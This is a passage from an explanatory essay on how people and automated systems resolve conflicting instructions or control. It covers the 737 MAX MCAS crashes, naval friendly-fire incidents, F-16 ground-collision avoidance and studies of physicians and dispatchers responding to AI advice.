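Checking the warning is also harder than it looks. If the cockpit map uses the same spoofed position, it will show the same mountains, just as the controller's altitude readings agreed with Aeroperú 603's false altimeters. Near the ground, a radio altimeter is a better check because it doesn't use the aircraft's position data. In cruise, the ordinary altimeter is enough if the crew already know the height of the region's highest ground.

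An airline could keep most of the speed of a fixed rule by writing the exception in advance. For example, crews might agree before entering an affected area to treat a terrain warning as false if the altimeter shows them well above every mountain within a few hundred miles. Below that height, they would obey the warning. The crew would still need to use judgement, but at a briefing instead of during the warning.

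### Red lights that overrule a clearance

Runway status lights follow a different kind of rule, under which a pilot may enter or cross a runway only with a controller's clearance and no red lights showing. At some large airports, mainly in the United States, these lights in the pavement come on automatically when sensors detect that a runway is unsafe to enter or cross. Controllers do not operate them. A pilot who has clearance but sees red lights must stop and tell the controller. When the lights go out, the pilot still needs a clearance.

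This rule wouldn't work for conflicts between TCAS and a controller, because neither instruction is the cautious one. When a controller says "descend" and TCAS issues a "climb" instruction, both instructions are meant to prevent a collision, and the aircraft can't stop in mid-air while the crew ask questions. A pilot at the edge of a runway can usually wait a minute with little harm. The same red lights are harder to obey for a pilot already accelerating to take off, because braking at high speed is also dangerous.

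A false red light also does less harm than a false instruction to climb, because it delays a few aircraft, whereas the false instruction can send an aircraft towards another one. A rule that pilots follow the more restrictive signal can therefore work despite many false alarms, as long as stopping is safe and the delays do not lead pilots to ignore the lights.

### When a rule beats judgement

A fixed rule has the clearest advantage when two people must choose compatible actions without talking to each other. Suppose each of two crews would choose the right direction 90% of the time, with independent errors. They would go in opposite directions, as they should, 82% of the time (81% when both are right and 1% when both are wrong). They would be safer if they both obeyed a system that gave them compatible directions only 85% of the time, even though each crew might correctly believe that its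 own judgement was more reliable than the system's.

That argument weakens quickly if people don't comply. If each crew independently went against the system 10% of the time, they would go in opposite directions only about 72% of the time, which is worse than if both had relied on their own judgement. Partial compliance can lose the advantage of a coordinated system, which is a good reason to keep legitimate exceptions few and easy for everyone to predict.

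The case for a fixed rule also depends on how much time the crew has. A crew with 20 seconds might spend ten comparing TCAS with what they can see, and so lose half of the possible separation. With ten minutes, the same comparison would reduce the separation by almost nothing, and a rule against making it would be hard to defend. The Aeroperú crew had more than ten minutes, and a rule to believe the altimeter would have been disastrous for them because the altimeter was wrong throughout.

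The night operator at the chemical plant has two minutes, and nobody else is choosing a manoeuvre on the assumption that she will obey the alarm. She therefore lacks the best reason pilots have for giving up their own judgement. As with the runway lights, a rule that she must follow the alarm over the AI adviser could still suit her plant if a shutdown leaves the process safe, because a mistaken one would then lose only production. Her position would be closer to a pilot's if the alarm also signalled the operator of a neighbouring unit to divert its gas into a pipe that only her shutdown would empty. That operator would be relying on her to obey, and keeping the process running could be dangerous even if she was right about the sensor.

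## What happens when a person and a machine both try to control the same thing?

A precedence rule specifies which instruction the operator should follow, but she still operates the controls herself. In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, however, software and pilots moved the same control surface in opposite directions, and each could undo the other's changes.

### Trimming against MCAS

An airliner's stabiliser is the small horizontal wing at its tail. Pilots trim the aircraft by tilting the stabiliser, which raises or lowers the nose without constant pushing or pulling on the control column. The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when it was already at a steep angle to the airflow. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilted the stabiliser to bring the nose down.

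The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), which draws on the preliminary accident reports, describes how MCAS originally worked. MCAS activated when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, was above a threshold. A high reading from one sensor was enough to meet the angle condition. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with the trim switches on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS tilted the stabiliser again five seconds later.

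On Lion Air flight 610, which left Jakarta on 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right throughout the flight. At take-off, the captain's control column began to shake to warn of a stall. His airspeed and altitude readings were lower than the first officer's, and the crew received alerts that the readings didn't match. The first officer asked a controller for the aircraft's altitude and later its speed, as the Aeroperú crew had done.

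The shaking column and the low airspeed reading both indicated a stall, but only because the same faulty sensor affected both, another common-cause error. The evidence against a stall was on the first officer's side of the cockpit.

Once the flaps were up, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS trimmed it down again. The crew then extended the flaps, which kept MCAS inactive for almost two minutes until they retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS trimmed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew countered every input, but only partly toward the end, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

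If the crew only partly reverse each automatic input, the remaining errors can add up. Suppose each input moves the stabiliser ten units and the crew move it back eight. After five rounds it is ten units out of place, as far as one uncorrected input would have moved it.

The pilots could have stopped the automatic trimming with two cutout switches that disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor. A different crew had used them on the aircraft's previous flight, which had the same faulty readings. After countering the trim several times, that crew noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain switched the motor off, then back on, and saw the problem return almost immediately. He switched it off again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. His brief test helped distinguish between possible explanations, which the Aeroperú crew's many actions did not.

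What they learned did not reach the next crew. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light. KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), from the Indonesian investigators, reports that the written defect entry was incomplete and that MCAS had not been disclosed. The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) adds the investigators' finding that Boeing had not correctly developed the indicator for this sensor error, so the crew could not tell maintenance staff which sensor to check.

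### When the override takes something away

On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 faced the same conflict shortly after leaving Addis Ababa. The left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right. According to the NTSB, the captain partly countered the first automatic input and fully countered the second, but the nose was still trimmed too low. The crew discussed the cutout switches and, based on the flight data, apparently then used them.

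The switches stopped MCAS, but they also disconnected the pilots' own electric trim. The crew could stop the software only by giving up the quickest way to undo its nose-down trim, and they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder captured two brief nose-up trim inputs, which suggests that the motor was back on. Five seconds later, MCAS trimmed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

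In hindsight, the order of the steps mattered, because trimming the nose fully up before switching off the motor would have left less to correct by hand. A crew who took the right steps in the wrong order, with the control column shaking and their instruments showing conflicting readings, could find themselves unable to correct the trim.

Boeing had tested pilots' responses to unwanted MCAS movement in a simulator. The pilots felt the column forces increase and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop. But the column did not shake and there were no speed or altitude alerts, because Boeing did not simulate the sensor failure that would have caused them. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, trim against it immediately and follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. On that basis, it rated the hazard "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

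The NTSB concluded that these assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of several alerts at once. The pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed on any of the three flights, including the one that landed safely. When the report came out, the NTSB stressed that the report dealt with this gap and did not analyse the pilots' actions, so we can't tell from it how much better a typical crew would have done.

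Boeing later changed MCAS so that it activates only if both sensors agree, only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the control column. The sensor comparison makes a false activation less likely. The other two changes limit the harm if one happens, even if the pilots never work out what is wrong.

### Steering that moved to the next seat

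The crew of the destroyer USS John S. McCain lost track of which of their own stations had the steering, although no software was opposing them. Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the ship was approaching the crowded Singapore Strait with one sailor, the helmsman, controlling both steering and speed. The captain saw him struggling to hold the course and ordered the team to pass speed control to a second sailor, the lee helmsman, in the next seat. According to the Navy's published account of the collision, the team accidentally transferred the steering as well.

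The helmsman reported that he had lost steering. The steering still worked, but it now responded only to the station beside him. The screens showed which station had control, but nobody on the watch team recognised what had happened.

The transfer also returned the rudder to the centre. The helmsman had been holding it slightly to the right to keep the ship straight, so the ship began to swing left, which looked like a breakdown. The NTSB's separate investigation found that the steering was in a backup mode in which one station could take control without the other's agreement. This mode lets the crew steer from another station if one fails, but it can also let someone take control from a working station by accident.

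The captain then ordered the ship to slow down. The transfer of the speed control had unlinked the throttles for the two propeller shafts, so the lee helmsman slowed only the left shaft. The right shaft kept driving the ship for another 68 seconds, which tightened the turn to the left. The throttles were on a touch screen. With physical levers, he might have felt that one was further forward than the other.

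Sailors at a backup station near the stern regained steering about three minutes after the helmsman's report, too late to avoid the tanker Alnic MC. Ten sailors died. The captain had tried to reduce the helmsman's workload by giving some of the controls to someone else. This is normally sensible, but it was dangerous in heavy traffic and on a console that made it easy to transfer more than the captain had ordered.

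### Two sidesticks, one aircraft

In Airbus airliners, each pilot has a sidestick, a small control lever beside the seat, and the two are not mechanically connected. If both pilots move their sticks, the computers add the inputs together, up to the most that one stick could command. For example, if one pilot pulls back halfway and the other pushes forward halfway, the two inputs cancel out.

Neither pilot can feel the other's input, so when both move their sticks, green lights flash in front of them and a voice announces "dual input". Either pilot can then press a button on the stick to take priority, which disables the other stick for as long as the button is held. A voice announces which side has priority, and a red arrow lights up in front of the pilot who has lost it. If both press the button, priority goes to whoever pressed it last. If one pilot holds the button for about 40 seconds,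 the other stick stays disabled even after the button is released, though its pilot can restore it by pressing their own button.

These rules always decide which pilot has control, regardless of which one is right. During the stall of Air France 447, the co-pilot who was not flying took priority, and the pilot flying took it back almost at once without saying so. The system worked as designed, and control returned to the pilot who was holding the nose up.

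On an Airbus, the computers also limit what either pilot can command, and normally stop them from flying the aircraft into a state that would damage it or cause a loss of control. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, contrast these "hard" limits with Boeing's "soft" ones, which trigger a warning that pilots can override. They note that both manufacturers have good safety records, and suggest that MCAS may have departed from Boeing's principle of designing for what pilots already know.

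### A takeover in the last second and a half

The automatic ground collision avoidance system that the U.S. Air Force introduced on F-16 fighters in 2014 is a more direct case of a machine taking control. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and then gives control back. Its designers ranked their priorities in this order:

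1. Do no harm.
2. Do not impede the pilot.
3. Avoid collisions.

Fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, and they would soon switch off a collision avoidance system that kept interrupting them. The system's designers therefore put avoiding collisions last among its priorities. They made it wait until about a second and a half before the last chance to recover, by which time an alert pilot would almost certainly have pulled up.

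Waiting also makes a pilot's inaction stronger evidence that the pilot will not pull up. Suppose that in 100,000 steep descents, 100 pilots are unconscious or disoriented and will not pull up. Five seconds before the last chance to recover, 90% of the alert pilots have not pulled up either, because they still have time. A takeover then would be needed in only about one case in 900. If only 1% of alert pilots still have not pulled up when a second and a half remains, a takeover would be needed in about one case in 11. Most takeovers would still be unnecessary, but each would take control from the pilot for only a few seconds.

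By 2019, the Air Force credited the system with saving seven F-16s and eight pilots, and it has added more since. This count leaves out any harm from unwanted takeovers, and the Air Force has an interest in the programme's success. In a well-known 2016 case, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn and his aircraft dived towards the ground while his instructor called to him over the radio. The evidence in cases like this is unusually strong, because an unconscious pilot could not have recovered in time without help.

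The system's reason for taking control ends once the aircraft is clear of the ground. The condition that triggered MCAS ended only when the sensor reading fell, and a broken sensor could keep that reading high for the whole flight.

### Weapons that fire unless someone stops them

An operator can't undo an air defence system's action once its missile has hit. The U.S. Army's Patriot and the U.S. Navy's Aegis both find aircraft and missiles by radar, help identify them and guide interceptors to them. Kahn and colleagues describe similar modes in both systems. In one, the system picks out threats and a person decides whether to fire. In another, the system fires by itself at anything that meets set conditions, though a person can halt the engagement.

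The Army and Navy have used these modes differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, partly because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. The Navy relied more on its sailors. Several of them take part in identifying each contact, even when Aegis can do so automatically.

Patriot missile batteries were involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In one, a Patriot battery was mistakenly targeted. In the other two, Patriot batteries shot down coalition aircraft, which New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) identifies as a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy jet. Three people died. The Tornado's transponder had failed to identify it as friendly, and the Patriot crew apparently lacked training and a piece of equipment that might have prevented the mistake.

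According to Kahn and colleagues, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of these incidents, and an operator confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified contact, so automatic mode doesn't fully explain what happened. A researcher they cite calls a semi-automatic system with poorly trained staff "de facto a fully automated system". The Army's training had emphasised rote drills and fast reactions, so requiring an operator's approval provided little check on the system.

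The shootdown of three American F-15s over Kuwait in March 2026 shouldn't count as evidence about Patriot. New Lines Magazine suggested that a Patriot was responsible, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that a Kuwaiti fighter was suspected and that the official investigation was still under way.

Relying more on people did not prevent the cruiser USS Vincennes from shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a military aircraft descending. Unlike the Patriot operators, who trusted a wrong identification, the Vincennes crew failed to take in a correct one.

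### What the Gettysburg's screens showed

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two American F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet ejected before a missile destroyed it. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to too little joint training, weak cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", which means speaking up firmly when a colleague is about to make a mistake. The Navy's full report is heavily redacted, but several news outlets have described its contents.

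The returning jets appeared on the cruiser's screens as unknown contacts, according to The Washington Times (2025). A new shift had just taken over in the combat information centre, where the crew track aircraft and control the weapons. The new crew did not know that the ship's Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) equipment, which recognises friendly aircraft by their coded replies, was faulty. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists symptoms such as out-of-date IFF information and a failure to match IFF replies with shared tracking data. The crew mistook at least one of the jets for an anti-ship missile.

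Their other sources of information were weak too. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) says that Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. People on the cruiser also thought all the friendly aircraft had landed. TWZ adds that the ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and that the radar aircraft overhead also had problems.

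How likely an unknown contact is to be hostile depends on whether the IFF is working. Suppose that 20% of approaching contacts are hostile, and that working equipment gets a reply from 95% of friendly aircraft and from no hostile ones. A contact that doesn't reply then has about an 83% chance of being hostile. If the equipment is broken and gets no replies at all, the missing reply is no evidence, and the chance stays at 20%. The new shift were probably reasoning as if the equipment worked, because nobody had told them it was broken.

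Some of the evidence suggested that the contacts were friendly, and several people had the authority to intervene, but none did so in time. At 11:25 p.m. UTC, the strike group's legal adviser saw the colour for friendly forces on a contact that others had identified as a missile. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, the battle watch captain, an officer on the strike group's staff, gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. The two launches came within about a minute of each other. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that investigators thought the admiral should have stopped the second shot.

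The investigators put most of the blame on the Gettysburg's captain, whose decision to fire they called "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). They also criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. Both findings may be fair, but different officers could have faced the same misleading screen. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, and an official said that the IFF problem was not limited to cruisers.

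### Who should have the last word?

People often argue about whether a human should always be able to override a machine as if every automatic system were the same. In these cases, the machine's power varies a good deal:

| System | What starts its action | Can the operator stop it? | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS, as delivered | One high sensor reading | Yes, briefly with the trim switches or fully with the cutout | When the reading falls |
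| MCAS, as redesigned | High readings from both sensors | Yes, with the control column | After one activation |
| Airbus flight limits | A command beyond the limit | No, in normal operation | When the command is back within the limit |
| F-16 ground avoidance | A predicted crash within moments | Yes | When the path is clear |
| Patriot or Aegis, automatic | A contact that meets set conditions | Yes, if someone acts in time | After the engagement |

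Only the Airbus limits hold when a pilot keeps trying to exceed them. The F-16's system takes control when the pilot has done nothing, but a conscious pilot can still override it. It is therefore consistent to want the machine to act when the operator doesn't respond and to want the operator to have the final say when she does.

The best case for a permanent human override is that designers can't foresee every fault. MCAS could not detect that its only active sensor was wrong, but the crew of the earlier Lion Air flight noticed the pattern and cut power to the stabilizer trim motor. Without the cutout switches, that flight might well have crashed too. An override also lets someone act on information that no sensor measures, such as a radio call from the aircraft that the missiles are chasing.

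But if wrongly stopping an action does as much harm as letting a wrong one through, an override helps only when people stop more wrong actions than right ones. Suppose a machine takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are wrong, and its operators stop 80 of the wrong ones but also 2% of the right ones, or 198. The override is then worthwhile only if a wrong action does more than about two and a half times as much harm as stopping a right one. Shooting down a friendly aircraft could easily do that much harm, but so could stopping a right action, if it let a missile reach a ship.

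The case for letting the machine prevail is strongest when the operator can't respond, or can't respond fast enough. An unconscious pilot can't make a judgement, and a ballistic missile may arrive before a person can check anything. Hard limits can also protect people in less extreme conditions. A startled pilot can pull as hard as possible to avoid a mountain without judging how much the aircraft can take. But on the rare occasion when exceeding the limit is the only way to survive, or when a bad sensor causes the computers to apply it wrongly, the limit would prevent the pilot from doing the right thing.

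The better arguments for machine control therefore apply only to a narrow group of actions, those that are brief, do little harm if needless, and respond to a danger the machine can detect reliably from more than one source. The F-16's pull-up comes close to meeting these conditions. MCAS as delivered failed nearly all of them, and an automatic missile launch can't be harmless if the target is friendly, however reliable the radar. When a machine fails the conditions, the operator should be able to stop it permanently with one action, without first diagnosing the fault.

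Such a switch also has to leave the night operator able to do the job herself. If her plant let its AI adviser move the feed valve, a switch that cut power to the valve's motor would stop the AI. But if the valve was already wide open, she would have to send someone to close it by hand. A better switch would disconnect only the AI and leave the motor under her control.

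## How do professionals respond when an AI model contradicts them?

A switch that disconnects an AI is useful only if the operator decides the AI is wrong. The most controlled evidence on how people make that decision comes from medicine, where researchers can show many physicians the same case, with or without AI advice, and compare their choices.

Physicians, like people in other fields, sometimes reject correct advice and sometimes follow wrong advice. They often dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their first impressions, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. But *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites earlier work in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong advice on mammograms in 33% to 48% of cases. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some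 of it inaccurate. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that the physicians could not effectively filter out the bad advice.

Professionals can also respond to an AI's advice without either following or rejecting it. In a recent study of sepsis, many physicians seem to have changed their plans after seeing an AI's advice, but without adopting the plan it recommended.

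### Moving towards the advice without taking it

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which blood pressure can fall so low that the organs don't get enough blood. Physicians can raise it with fluids or with drugs called vasopressors, but too much fluid can collect in the lungs. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested 228 American critical care physicians on written cases in which the signs conflicted. In one, a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection had a blood pressure of 71/53 after a litre of fluid, which was a reason to give more. But she was slightly short of breath and her lungs crackled faintly, which can be a sign of too much fluid. Her laboratory results had not arrived.

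The AI in this study searches hospital records for the 100 cases most like the current one and groups them by treatment. It then recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate, out of 12 combinations of fluid and vasopressor decisions. Suppose that 10% of the patients who received no vasopressor died, compared with 20% of those who received one. The AI would favour no vasopressor. But physicians may have withheld the drug from patients who were already recovering and so were less likely to die anyway. The researchers matched patients by severity of illness, which reduces this problem but may not remove it, so a physician could have good reason to disagree with the AI.

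Sivaraman and colleagues first compared the AI's choices with the decisions physicians had actually made for 6,928 patients. They estimated that the AI's choices would have led to better outcomes overall, but not when the plausible treatments differed widely or when readings were abnormal in many organ systems. The AI also contradicted physicians more often in these cases. For example, it matched their vasopressor decisions 90.5% of the time overall, but only 81.8% of the time when the plausible treatments differed widely.

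In the experiment, which ran from October to December 2025, each physician worked through four to six difficult cases and chose from 14 to 16 treatments for the next four hours. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three kinds of advice:

- Recommended treatment: the one treatment with the lowest estimated risk of death.
- Options to consider: two or three treatments with low estimated risks.
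- Options to avoid: one to three treatments with the highest estimated risks.

Each physician also made one decision without advice. Five experienced intensive care physicians had already rated every treatment without seeing the AI's output, and the researchers counted the top-rated treatments as optimal.

| Advice | Physicians' optimal choices | Optimal choices if they had always followed the advice |
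|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three kinds of advice made a statistically significant difference compared with no advice. Physicians who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, but this difference was only just significant (p = 0.049) in the analysis the researchers had originally planned, which used the full range of expert ratings.

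The share of physicians who chose exactly the treatment the AI recommended rose from 8.0% without advice to 26.8% with it, and the increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. Physicians who saw a recommendation still did much better than if they had always followed it, though they would also have done much better than that by ignoring it completely.

The quality of the advice did affect how often physicians chose a treatment one step away from the recommended one, such as the same fluids with one vasopressor instead of none. When the advice was poor, the share choosing these neighbouring treatments rose from 25.5% to 38.8%, though this increase alone was not statistically significant. When the advice was good, the share fell from 48.7% to 21.3%. For the woman with the kidney infection, the share planning to add a vasopressor only if fluid did not work rose by 24 percentage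 points among physicians who saw a recommendation. The AI could not have recommended this plan because none of its 12 options was conditional.

Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation". It plausibly explains how bad advice could lead to a good decision, but they added the analysis after collecting the data, and it rests on six cases. Moving one step towards poor advice helps only if that step leads to a better treatment. It often did in these cases, but in others the best treatment might lie in the opposite direction, and the same habit would make decisions worse.

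Physicians who saw options to consider were more likely to choose one of them, even when the suggestions were poor. With poor suggestions, the share doing so rose from 1.8% to 17.8%. When the AI warned against a good treatment, the share choosing it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. The researchers had expected both kinds of advice with options to leave physicians more room for their own judgement.

### Second thoughts and second looks

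After the cases, 158 of the physicians wrote comments about the AI. Seven said it made them think harder about the patient or re-evaluate the case, and five of these had seen a single recommendation. One reported spending more time on the patient because "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision." Twelve physicians said the AI was helpful as a prompt to reconsider their plan.

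Six physicians, five of whom had seen options to consider, complained that the AI's suggestions contradicted each other. One wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." If one suggestion is to give fluid and another is to remove it, the physician still has to choose between them and also has to work out why the AI suggested both. Four physicians took the AI's output as a sign that there was no right answer. They may have been right, since in some cases even the experts' top-rated treatment scored only 5 out of 7. Many of the physicians who saw options to avoid would have preferred to know what to do instead.

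The physicians also chose from a list of ways the AI had influenced them. Those who saw a single recommendation were significantly more likely to say that it had given them an initial plan or made them second-guess their own. They were also more likely to say that it had made them reassess the patient, but that difference was not significant. Physicians could lose confidence in a plan without looking more closely at the patient, so the evidence that contradictions make physicians doubt themselves is somewhat stronger than the evidence that contradictions make them reassess the patient.

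The median decision took 106 seconds, but the researchers did not compare decision times with and without advice, so we can't tell how long the extra thinking took. They also didn't ask how confident physicians were before and after seeing the AI's output, so we don't know whether the physicians who became less sure were the ones who had been wrong.

### When the AI gets worse during the work

A randomised study in npj Digital Medicine tested what happens when an AI deteriorates while physicians are using it, whereas the AI in the sepsis study worked the same way throughout. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026), a commentary on human oversight of AI, reports the main results. The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped them classify heart sounds, then reduced its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about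 58%.

Only six of the 48 physicians (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become worse. When the researchers asked directly, 18 (37.5%) said so. Neely reasonably concludes that the physicians did not reliably override the AI even in the last block of cases. Still, they overrode it often. If the AI was wrong every time, every correct answer in that block came from a physician who disagreed with it. They apparently rejected individual answers without concluding that the AI had failed.

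Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose each sound is either normal or abnormal, a physician working alone is right 75% of the time, and the physician and the AI err independently. They would disagree in 30% of cases if the AI is right 90% of the time, 45% if it is right 60% of the time, and 50% if it is right 50% of the time. In a block of 20 sounds, the drop in AI accuracy from 60% to 50% would add only one disagreement, which would be very hard to notice.

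Even when disagreements increase sharply, the physician can't tell from them who is getting worse. In this example, the physician and the AI would disagree half the time if the AI were guessing, but also if the AI were still right 90% of the time and the physician were guessing. Someone who had learned to trust the AI in the first block and received no feedback might reasonably have suspected that the later sounds were harder. The fall in reliability to 0% should be easier to notice, because disagreements would then rise to 75%.

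The study was small, 38% of the participants were still in training, and an AI rarely fails so abruptly in practice. Neely says the researchers call the study initial evidence.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A common proposal for reducing reliance on AI is to have people make their own judgement before they see the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means making people think before they accept an answer. In theory, judging first should also help them notice when an AI is getting worse. A physician who sees the AI's answer first may be drawn towards it and never discover that they would have disagreed with it.

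One group in the heart-sound study worked this way, and it didn't improve their performance. In the last block they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. Neely doesn't explain the difference.

Physicians who make a judgement before seeing the AI's answer may discover a disagreement but have no way to resolve it. If a physician hears a normal heart and the AI then classifies the sound as abnormal, the physician can only compare their confidence in their own answer with their confidence in the AI's, unless there is something else to check. The AI did very well at the start, which favours its answer. An early judgement would help more if the physician had to write down the evidence for it and could then check whether the AI had missed that evidence.

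The test material may also have misled the physicians before they saw the AI's answer. In the last block, the researchers deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues. A physician who relied on the misleading cue would have formed a wrong first judgement, and sticking to that judgement would have been a mistake even though the physician formed it independently of the AI.

The gap between 52% and 65% could also be partly due to chance, because the two groups were small, with only 48 physicians between them. The result therefore gives more reason to doubt that judging first is a sufficient safeguard than to believe that it does harm. Neely suggests testing a review directly by putting known errors among the AI's answers and counting how many the reviewers catch.

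### An alert during an emergency call

Physicians in both of these studies worked on test cases, but an older trial in Copenhagen tested contradictions during real emergencies. A person in cardiac arrest needs chest compressions immediately, and the emergency dispatcher has to recognise the arrest from the caller's words alone. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that analysed calls as they happened and updated its estimate of the probability of an arrest every second. When the estimate passed a threshold, the dispatcher could receive an alert on the main screen.

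On its own, the model detected 85.0% of confirmed cardiac arrests across about 169,000 calls in 2018 and 2019, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. For the trial, the researchers randomly showed or suppressed the model's alerts, then compared the calls in which the patient was in cardiac arrest.

| | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert suppressed (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
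| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher started instructions for chest compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The alerts appeared about 20 seconds before the dispatchers recognised the arrest, but dispatchers who saw them were no faster on average. In 22 calls, the dispatcher did not recognise the arrest even though a correct alert was on the screen.

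The trial found no significant improvement, but it could easily have missed a useful one. Blomberg and colleagues planned it to detect a difference of about 10 percentage points, but dispatchers who saw no alert already recognised 90.5% of these cardiac arrests, so the largest possible gain was 9.5 points. The results are compatible with anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of about seven.

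Dispatchers also had an understandable reason to doubt the alerts, because more than four in five were false. Only about 0.7% of calls involved a cardiac arrest, so even after an alert the chance of one was only about 18%. As with the pressure alarm, sending help at that chance is worthwhile if missing an arrest does more than about five times as much harm as a needless response.

In this case, obeying the alerts would probably have been the better policy. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that if dispatchers had obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances, increasing total dispatches by 2.7%. That is about 28 more ambulances for each additional arrest recognised. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many ambulances are free. The trial also can't show how false alerts affected other callers, because the researchers excluded those calls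 from the main comparison.

*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* uses the Copenhagen tool as an example of an AI that gives no explanation for its predictions. A dispatcher who disagreed with an alert could not tell whether the model had picked up something the caller said or had misinterpreted it. Knowing which words triggered the alert might have helped the dispatcher decide what to ask the caller, but the trial did not test this.

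Later research has added little certainty. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviewed studies published between January 2021 and August 2026 and found only two randomised trials, including the one in Copenhagen. In the other, by Spangler and colleagues, a model assessed patients' risk when ambulances were scarce. Dispatchers prioritised patients correctly in 68.3% of cases with the model and 62.5% without it. The difference was barely statistically significant, and Lee and colleagues judged the trial to be at high risk of bias. The trial also tested decisions about which patient should get an ambulance first, so it doesn't show whether dispatchers now respond better to cardiac arrest alerts.

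Lee and colleagues also describe an analysis of the errors a cardiac arrest model made in use. The model often missed arrests when callers described the symptoms misleadingly or said the patient was breathing normally. Dispatchers rely on the same callers, so these descriptions could mislead them too. The model would then fail to contradict the dispatcher when a correction was most needed.

### What hospital staff do about a disagreement

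In ordinary hospital work, staff can change how they use an AI as well as decide whether to accept its answers. INSEAD Knowledge's *Unravelling the Deep Tensions of Human-AI Collaboration*, an article in a business school's magazine, describes observations of Danish hospital staff who used AI to help interpret medical images. Some paused at unexpected moments, checked outputs twice or did not accept the AI's reading until they could reconcile it with what they saw. Others changed the order of their work, making their own assessment before consulting the AI.

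According to INSEAD Knowledge, these clinicians judged first because they wanted to keep feeling in charge of a decision they were responsible for. The heart-sound study doesn't show that they were wrong to want this, because a procedure can make it clearer who decided without making the decision more accurate.

The INSEAD Knowledge article describes the pauses as intelligent adaptation that outsiders mistake for resistance. That may be true, but the article doesn't report how often staff paused, how long they took or how often they then changed a diagnosis. To an observer, a pause that catches an error looks much like one that only delays the patient. One radiology department used the AI as a second reader and encouraged clinicians to write down where they disagreed with it, then discuss the patterns together. This practice could help to distinguish the two kinds of pause. If the department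 also recorded which reading proved right, staff would gradually learn which kinds of disagreement to take seriously.

In *Sorting Out Agencies in AI-supported Radiological Work Practices*, Galsgaard and Buch studied two Danish radiology departments in 2022 and 2023. They observed and interviewed 14 people, including radiographers, who take the images, and radiologists, who interpret them. They conclude that learning when to trust, question or override the AI had become a form of expertise.

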